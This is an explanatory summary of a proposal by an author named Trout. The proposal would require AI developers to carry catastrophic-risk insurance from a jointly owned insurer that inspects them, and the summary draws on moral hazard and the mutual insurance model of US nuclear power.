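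Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of insured damage. A fair annual premium is $200 million. If better precautions reduce the chance to 0.2%, the premium falls to $40 million, so the company has a reason to spend up to $160 million a year on them. This works only if the insurer can see the precautions. Otherwise, the premium stays the same, and the company has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance because someone else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard.

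Trout asks when an insurer's supervision of its customers outweighs the moral hazard that insurance creates. He finds that some insurers have inspected their customers, paid for safety research and enforced private safety codes. Others have set premiums too low in order to win business, or encouraged box-ticking that helped customers avoid liability. He expects insurance to do the most good for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, which markets tend to neglect.

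American nuclear power comes closest to what he proposes for AI. If damage from an accident exceeds the owner's private insurance, other reactor owners have to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, so they have a financial interest in one another's safety. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspectors, whose ratings affect the premiums plants pay to an insurer they jointly own. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades, though regulation and training also improved.

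Trout wants governments to require insurance for catastrophic AI risks only, from a specialised insurer that the main developers would ideally own together. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, since it would in effect be insuring itself. Joint ownership would be harder for AI companies than for power companies, which mostly don't compete for the same customers. An AI company would have to let an insurer owned by its rivals inspect its most valuable secrets, or trust inspectors to keep them.
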